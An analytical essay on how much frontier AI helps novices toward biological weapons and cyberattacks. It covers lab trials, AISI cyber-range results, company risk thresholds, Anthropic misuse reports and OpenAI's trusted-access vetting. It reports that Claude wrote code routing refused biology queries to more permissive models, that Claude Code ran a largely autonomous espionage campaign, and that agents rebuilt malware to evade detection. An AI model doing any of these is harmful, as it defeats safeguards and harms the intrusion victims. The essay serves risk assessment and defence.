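Real steps are probably not independent, because the same people carry them out. In the extreme case, half of all groups would succeed at every step and the other half at none. The average success rate would still be 50% for each step, but it would also be 50% for the whole attempt. If AI raised the share of capable groups to 70%, the overall rate would rise only by a factor of 1.4. Real groups fall between this extreme and full independence, so multiplying average success rates probably understates how often attempts would succeed and overstates how much AI would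 change that. Some links between steps have the opposite effect, because a group that spends its money repairing one failure has less for the next step, and each extra purchase gives the police another chance to notice.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

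The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to work out which supplies they needed. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so they could not have hindered the AI group. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

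Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four people in the AI group completed it (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. With only nine successes, however, the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

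In the separate task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. One likely reason is that beginners learn more about handling cells from watching someone do it than from reading about it.

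Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggests AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that very probably contains the true value) from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is close to the 1.4 in the invented example, but the range is too wide to support a forecast. At 0.74, each 50% step would fall to 37% and the overall chance to about 0.3%. At 2.62, each step's success rate would exceed 100%, which is impossible.

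The gains also did not visibly multiply within the trial. If the three core tasks had been independent, a 1.42-fold gain at each would have made completing all of them about 2.9 times as likely. The pooled estimate for the whole core sequence was only 1.32. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 1.42 refers to a hypothetical new task, and both are very uncertain. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, treats overall success as the product of the success rates at each task. That holds only if each rate is measured among people who completed the earlier tasks. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so the tasks were linked.

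The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy, hide or release anything. It was also harder in some ways, because they could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined group could take longer and recruit a biologist.

### What changed with the 2026 models

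*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the trial's core tasks. Its findings weaken the conclusion, which some readers drew from the trial, that the need for manual skill protects the public whatever information the models can provide. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which seemed to show that the rest lacked practical skill. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and that four more had used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

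The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift. The 41% may overstate the beginners' ability, because those who chose correctly may also have been the most able. Better answers to old questions also don't prove that more beginners would finish. But the reanalysis shows that some of the failures came from bad advice, which better models can correct.

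Tests on a computer already show larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage, too small to distinguish from chance, and a RAND exercise in which attack plans written with AI were no more viable than those written without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a 2025 trial by Anthropic in which people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it.

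Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2026 that AI made beginners 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biology tasks that can be done on a computer. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on their study, points out that the actual scores were about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so beginners using AI were still wrong about five times in six. Because the tasks required no laboratory work, the result is mostly evidence about planning.

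Newer models also struggle to decide what to do after an experiment, which matters when a procedure goes wrong. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked each to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about two in five of the criteria, which the researchers had based on the laboratory's decisions. The agents interpreted past results well, and one-sentence hints showed they often had the knowledge they needed. A biologist could supply such a hint, but a beginner might not know one was needed. If so, current models may help people with some training more than they help complete novices.

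The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices used either Reflection's Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. They did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had few participants, one of them a marked outlier, and no statistically significant result. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it can't show how much either adds to an ordinary internet search. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

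Until someone publishes such a trial, the best laboratory evidence concerns models from mid-2025. Updating that evidence is slow, while developers now replace their best models every few months. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, puts the cost of the Hong trial at $1.9 million and says that a large trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and the lab could run trials more often. The government is providing £100 million, but Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, so the lab may depend heavily on the companies whose models it would test.

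### Where the companies draw their lines

Developers have to decide on safeguards before such evidence arrives, and they use capability thresholds to do so. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its policy, explains that a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use existing weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

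The CB-2 threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic used to define it by the help a model could give to moderately resourced teams with expert support. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to company policies, records that a model now reaches the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but replacing those specialists is harder than helping a competent team, so a model can now more easily stay below the threshold.

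In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, at CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave the later Opus 5 the same classification as Mythos 5. When it released Sonnet 5.5, it treated the model as CB-1 too and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

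OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry is close to CB-1. The company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, applies the level to a model that gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A higher level, "Critical", covers models that could help experts create dangerous new threats or carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so a model can reach High even if it adds nothing to what older AI systems already provide.

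These classifications do not necessarily conflict with the Hong trial, which found no clear benefit for beginners, because the trial tested older models and companies may apply a threshold as a precaution. When OpenAI first applied High to a product, ChatGPT Agent, in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic was similarly cautious when it released Opus 4, describing the stronger protections as "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). A CB-1 or High label is therefore a reason to restrict a model, but weak evidence that a beginner could build a weapon with it.

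### Five cases from Claude's users

Trials measure what people can do with AI when researchers ask them to. Anthropic's September 2026 report instead describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus to study how it spreads and evades the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer then set it up to send biology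 questions to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models had mostly helped with clerical tasks, data analysis and study design.

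The safeguards did less in the remaining cases. A reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. One told Claude to describe certain toxins and viral proteins vaguely in official progress reports. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep known weapons of mass harm from novices.

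Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. Anthropic says the cases do not show that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

Some of the public reaction went further than the report. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers", an accusation Anthropic had not made. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* has an alarming headline, but the article makes clear that Anthropic could not establish intent. The virologist Kristian Andersen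 took nearly the opposite view from Weber. According to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek article relaying reporting by Science, he regards many and perhaps all of the experiments as basic biology, since virologists routinely study mutations that have already appeared in nature.

Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions, countries, biological agents and techniques involved. It has a good reason, since naming scientists who may be innocent could put them in danger. But readers have only the company's own description of cases it selected as notable. The firmest finding is that people got around Anthropic's restrictions on where it offers Claude, since establishing this does not require judging anyone's research.

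These people wanted to be customers, so encrypting their connections would not have stopped them. Privacy protections helped some of them, since the platform in the first case used a service under which Anthropic kept no record of conversations. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, with checks on users and their institutions and enough stored data to detect misuse. The toxin cases support this up to a point, because a classifier given only the request cannot distinguish a painkiller project from a weapons project. But Anthropic also notes that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. A scientist in such a programme could pass an identity check and honestly answer every question about her purpose.

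## AI help with cyberattacks

The beginners in the Hong trial had to keep cells alive in a laboratory, but network attackers work almost entirely with software. A model that can write and run programs can therefore do much of the work itself instead of only giving advice.

Intruders usually work in stages. They look for organisations with exposed machines or careless staff and prepare their tools. They get in with a stolen password, a deceptive message or a flaw in a program. The first machine they reach rarely holds what they want, so they try to gain an administrator's rights and move to other machines (lateral movement). Then they copy data, lock it or shut systems down, and may leave themselves a way back in. The owner may notice them at any stage.

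AI reduces the human labour needed at every stage of a cyberattack, because many copies of a model can work at once, day and night. It can also reduce the skill an attacker needs by explaining an unfamiliar system or writing a tool for it. Speed matters most during lateral movement, when the intruder spreads from one machine to others in the network and defenders have to react before the intruder reaches something valuable.

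### Thirty-two steps through a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps and ends in control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The test starts with the attacker already inside the network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

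A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 runs of "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before.

Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. AISI had planted a route through The Last Ones for the attacker to find. The networks lacked the usual defensive tools, nobody was watching for intruders, and a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

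### Why a 30% success rate may be enough

An attacker whose first run fails can try again. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over five runs, that chance is about 83% (1 − 0.7^5) if each run has a 30% chance of success, and about 99% (1 − 0.4^5) if each has a 60% chance. Doubling the success rate of a single run therefore helps an attacker much less if they can make five runs.

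Five runs are not expensive. A long run on such a network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that price, five runs would cost roughly $2,100.

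The 83% is a rough figure, though. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which would put the chance of at least one success in five attempts anywhere from about 30% to more than 99%. Repeated runs against the same network are also not independent, because a step the model cannot do will stop it every time.

Defenders can also stop an attacker from making repeated attempts. Suppose that each run has a 30% chance of success, and that half of all failed runs alert the owner, who then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of success within five runs falls from 83% to about 46%. This lower figure applies to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry. An extortionist can avoid the reduction by spreading the five runs over five companies, since being shut out of one does not prevent an attack on the next.

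### Astra and OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks too. A model reaches it if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A system is "hardened" if its owner has taken steps to make it hard to break into.

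In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for GPT-6 Astra. It had rated earlier models no higher than "High". On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also built a test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. OpenAI also reported that in expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from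 an ordinary user account.

These results are serious, but they cover only one browser and one operating system, and the first condition requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence for the rest. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". Irregular also found that Astra scored 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

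AISI's next test, which bears on this disagreement, used Zero Energy, a simulated research company that took the institute five months to build and had much stronger protection and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took over the protected research network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would succeed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. An attacker with that success rate would rarely need more than one run.

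AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits of the test. The network's machines had automatic protection, but neither people nor AI responded to alarms. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a setup mistake let the models reach protected machines more easily than AISI had intended.

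The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' performance. That is a reasonable view of what the models can do in a laboratory, but the result does not set a minimum for their success against a company whose staff fight back, because the test had no active defenders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly says that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also warns that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

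### The attackers Anthropic caught

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, which it calls GTG-1002 and suspects was state-sponsored. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to existing software for testing network security. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Claude then scouted targets, broke in, moved through networks and chose what data to take, making decisions as it went. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 known techniques, no more than some low-risk attackers used. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think the campaign was dangerous because the attackers had linked those techniques so that Claude could carry out one after another by itself.

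They reached that view by comparing GTG-1002 with the wider population of attackers who used Claude. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, producing 13,873 observations. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage.

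Most of the activity was preparation. Of the accounts, 67.3% used Claude to develop malicious software and 64.7% to disguise files or code, but only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. The accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

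Anthropic caught all of these accounts and chose them from a larger number of banned accounts because their records were detailed enough to analyse. The study therefore can't show how common such misuse is, and the risk score does not measure whether an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample probably leaves out attackers who hid their purpose well, and it certainly leaves out anyone who ran a downloaded model. The data also end before AISI's first test of Mythos Preview.

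Anthropic's September 2026 report is also a selection of notable cases, and it describes fewer attackers in more detail. In most of its cyber cases, AI directly carried out or coordinated the work.

One was a Russian-speaking operator who targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the operator's malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Attackers normally have to spend time making new tools once defenders recognise the old ones, but here the agents did that work.

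Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another attack, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

A Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations and had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it. A French-speaking activist targeted political parties, media and think tanks in Europe, and took about 140,000 records that included people's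 political opinions.

Anthropic argues that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the claim and describes the Chinese operation as the work of two undergraduates. Both students already had technical training, since they were studying computer and communication engineering and one had been an intern at a security company. The group also had other members. Unlike the Hong trial in biology, these cases have no comparison group working without AI. They are much better evidence that AI saves labour and time than that it replaces skill. The larger study gives some support to the claim that AI replaces skill, because an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the risk score.

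The activist used stolen access keys for a month, and one of the criminal groups used a victim's key for about three weeks. An identity check would have approved the keys' rightful owners, so only someone who examined the requests or noticed a change in how an account was used could have caught the thieves.

### How intrusions could become a catastrophe

The harm in these cases was theft, extortion and spying, which is far less severe than mass death. Many intrusions would most easily add up to a catastrophe if the victims used the same vulnerable software, lives depended on it, and its owners were slow to fix it.

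The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which did not involve AI, came close to combining all three. It spread by itself through a flaw in Windows and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which cancelled thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A security researcher stopped the spread within hours, partly by luck, by registering a web address he had found in the program, which turned out to work as an off switch.

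Shared software lets one break-in reach many victims. In Anthropic's cases, a breach at one software supplier exposed data from about 200 of its customers, and a breach at another exposed thousands. A human gang would need a long time to go through that many organisations, but AI agents can work on them in parallel.

Attacks on infrastructure are harder to assess. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC's latest annual report counts 80 nationally significant incidents in Britain in the year to August 2026. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. But states usually have reasons to avoid mass killing, such as fear of retaliation, that a group like Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Breaking into a power company's office network also does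 not give an attacker control of its turbines. The best public evidence that a model can get from one to the other is three successful runs of Cooling Tower, which had no defenders.

Engadget reports that parts of the online service of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were unavailable for days after an AI-powered attack. Such an outage can cause hardship, but the department can restore a website. A lasting failure of water, power or hospital systems in many places at once would be far worse. AI makes it easier to attempt many break-ins at the same time, but there is still little public evidence that it can cause lasting physical damage on that scale.

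### Whether defenders can repair flaws in time

The same models can help defenders find and fix flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Logan Graham, who leads the company's testing for the programme, is quoted in The Decoder as saying that partners found "many thousands" of flaws of estimated high or critical severity in a few weeks, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year. AISI staff also used several leading models on a test copy of their own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real faults in two weeks.

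Owners have an advantage in this search because they can give a model both a program's source code and a running copy of the system. An outside attacker often lacks the code and has to probe the live system without being noticed. The security firm XBOW found in its tests that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. The Decoder reports that removing access to the running system hurt the model's performance even more than removing the code.

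After a software flaw is found, the maker has to confirm it, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else, and then every user has to install it. Once the maker releases the fix, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw and then look for users who have not installed it yet. AI can speed up the maker's work, but a hospital, for example, still has to find a time when it can safely restart its machines.

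The time defenders have depends partly on how soon similar abilities reach everyone. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI could not say whether open-weight models would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

Suppose a software maker learns of 2,000 serious flaws at once and can repair 50 a week, so the repairs take 40 weeks. If an open-weight model with the same abilities appeared after seven months, or about 30 weeks, 500 flaws would still be open. If it appeared after four months, more than 1,100 would be. Attackers would still have to find those flaws, but they could use the model to look for them. Finding flaws faster would help this company only if it also repaired them faster.

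The balance therefore differs between kinds of system. A cloud provider can install a repair once and protect all its customers within hours, the speed Haigh recommends, so AI may well help the defence more there. Power stations, water companies and factories often run old equipment that is hard to repair or cannot support modern protection. Haigh advises organisations to take systems offline if they cannot scan, repair or monitor them properly, but an operator who needs remote access to keep a plant running may not be able to do that quickly.

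## Checking who may use a dangerous capability

Defenders benefit from a head start only if developers can give them the best models while keeping attackers out. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a general way to do this, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and allows people to use it in some ways but not others.

Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer who shares the file cannot hold back only the part that makes harm possible, because users either know too little to run the model or know enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the whole chatbot, including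 its offensive answers, and everyone else could not use it at all.

Structured access needs "use controls", which determine who may use the model and for what. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, or vet customers before giving them access. Structured access also needs controls on modification and copying, so that users cannot remove the use controls. Running the model on a server provides much of this protection, since users have no copy to alter. The developer can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

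### What each step proves

A trusted access scheme adds a vetting procedure to a closed model. OpenAI launched one for cybersecurity work in February 2026, called Trusted Access for Cyber, and has since renamed it Daybreak. OpenAI publishes the scheme's rules in enough detail for readers to see what each step can establish.

Applicants first state who they are and what they want to do. Organisations describe their security work and the tasks they want help with. Applicants can easily lie on the form, so it proves little by itself, but it gives OpenAI clear grounds to ban someone who later does something else.

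The next step is to check identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals show a government document and go through the kind of "know your customer" checks that banks run. A company called Persona handles the process, which also uses signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Organisations complete a "Know Your Business" check, also through Persona, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. These checks don't reveal what a person intends, but if the documents are genuine, they tie the account to a real person or company. They also make a ban harder to evade, because a banned person needs another identity, not just another email address.

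OpenAI then considers the purpose, the risk and the applicant's ability to improve security for others. An employer can confirm that someone works in the field, but attackers may have real credentials too, as the former security intern in one of Anthropic's cases did.

Successful applicants get a tier of permissions, which limits the damage a wrongly admitted applicant can do but doesn't make admission decisions more reliable. A strong login then shows that whoever opens the account holds a device registered to it. OpenAI monitors what members do, to the extent that it can see their requests, and can return an account to ordinary access. Individuals also lose their approval if they turn off the required account protection. Revocation prevents further use, but the member keeps everything the model has already produced.

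None of these steps settles whether a particular job is authorised. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to repair the code or attack someone else who runs it. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission.

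A provider could check permission in some cases by asking the customer to place a secret value on the target system, as certificate authorities do before they vouch for a web address. This would show that the customer controls the server, but an intruder who had already taken it over would also pass. The check would not help with software that anyone can download, because neither a researcher nor a criminal needs permission to study a browser on their own laptop.

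### From a pilot to separate tiers

The February pilot offered automated identity checks to individuals and an invitation-only programme to researchers and teams who needed more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. It could also analyse compiled programs for flaws without their source code. OpenAI first offered the model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

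The May announcement gives an example of how the levels differed. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user's request to write a demonstration attack for a published flaw, but complied when a trusted member asked. It refused the trusted member's request to run the attack against a live machine, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. The example does not show the model checking who owned the machine.

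In August OpenAI divided the scheme into Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for tasks such as developing attacks and testing whether they work. At that time it offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations. Its current rules are narrower:

| Access | Who can apply | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
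| Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Red | Organisations only, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows that Red members can get answers to far more advanced requests than Blue members, who get few more than ordinary users. The test used requests such as ones to bypass a login or gain an administrator's rights. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members could use, answered 95.0%. Blue removes the external filters, but the model itself still refuses nearly all requests of this kind. The test counts answers whether or not they work, and it leaves out the everyday defensive tasks for which OpenAI recommends Blue. Even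 so, an impostor would gain far more help with these advanced tasks from Red access than from Blue, which would add little.

In November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber its "Critical" rating and released it to selected Red customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI claimed that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and had developed working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet.

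### How a passkey signs a login

A password is a secret that the user sends to a website at each login. Anyone who tricks the user into typing it on a fake page can log in as that user. A passkey replaces the password with a key pair of the kind used for digital signatures:

1. At registration, a small hardware key creates a private key *s* and a public key *p* for OpenAI's website. It sends *p* to the server and keeps *s*.
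2. At each login, the server sends a fresh random number *r*, called a challenge.
3. The browser adds *d*, the web address of the page that is actually open. The user approves the login, usually by touching the device, which then computes the signature σ = Sign(*s*, (*r*, *d*)).
4. The server uses *p* to check that σ matches both the challenge it sent and its own address.

If a thief builds a copy of the login page and forwards the real server's challenge to it, the device normally finds no passkey for the copy's address and signs nothing. Even if it did sign, the signature would cover the false address supplied by the browser, and the real server would reject it. Replaying an old signature fails because every login has a new challenge. A thief who breaks into the server's user database finds only public keys, which cannot sign a challenge.

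For individual Daybreak access, OpenAI also requires a private key that cannot leave the hardware. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify, since such passkeys can often sync to other devices. OpenAI uses attestation at registration to check the model of the applicant's device. The same protections disable login by password, email code or text message. A member who loses every registered device needs a recovery key and must wait 48 hours.

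OpenAI first required stronger account protection in June 2026, for individuals using its most permissive models. It then announced that all individual members would need a hardware key from 1 September, although existing members had until 1 October. Organisations follow different rules. In May OpenAI let them attest that their own login system resisted phishing, so the protection depended partly on the customer's word. It now requires Red organisations to use single sign-on, where staff log in through a system their employer manages.

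A hardware key keeps out a stranger with a stolen password, but it doesn't stop a member who wants to attack someone, because she can touch her own key and produce a valid signature. She could also lend the key to a friend.

Malware on an honest member's machine can still give an attacker access. After login, a server normally gives the browser or program a temporary credential so that the user need not approve each request by hand, and the malware can copy that credential. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* describes the resulting trade-off. Programs could not run unattended if every automated request needed the hardware key, but if some requests do not need it, an attacker can steal an open session.

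### A few partners or a split model

Anthropic chose a narrower approach for Claude Mythos Preview, which it opened only to the partners in Project Glasswing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that Anthropic announced that programme on 7 April 2026. OpenAI, which expanded its own scheme a week later, instead wanted objective checks that it could increasingly automate. It did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

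Anthropic's approach looks better if the only aim is to keep attackers out, because the risk grows with the number of users. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each user independently has a 0.1% chance of being dishonest or losing control of their account. With 50 users, the chance that at least one is a problem is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. With 5,000 users, it is more than 99%. But a single partner organisation may have many users. If 50 companies each give access to 100 employees, there are 5,000 users in total.

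Contractors further increase the number of people who can reach a model. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that people had used Mythos Preview without authorisation through a contractor's environment. Choosing partners carefully offers little protection if someone can reach the model through another company's systems. The developer therefore has to check how its partners and their suppliers control their accounts, which is harder than checking a name on an application.

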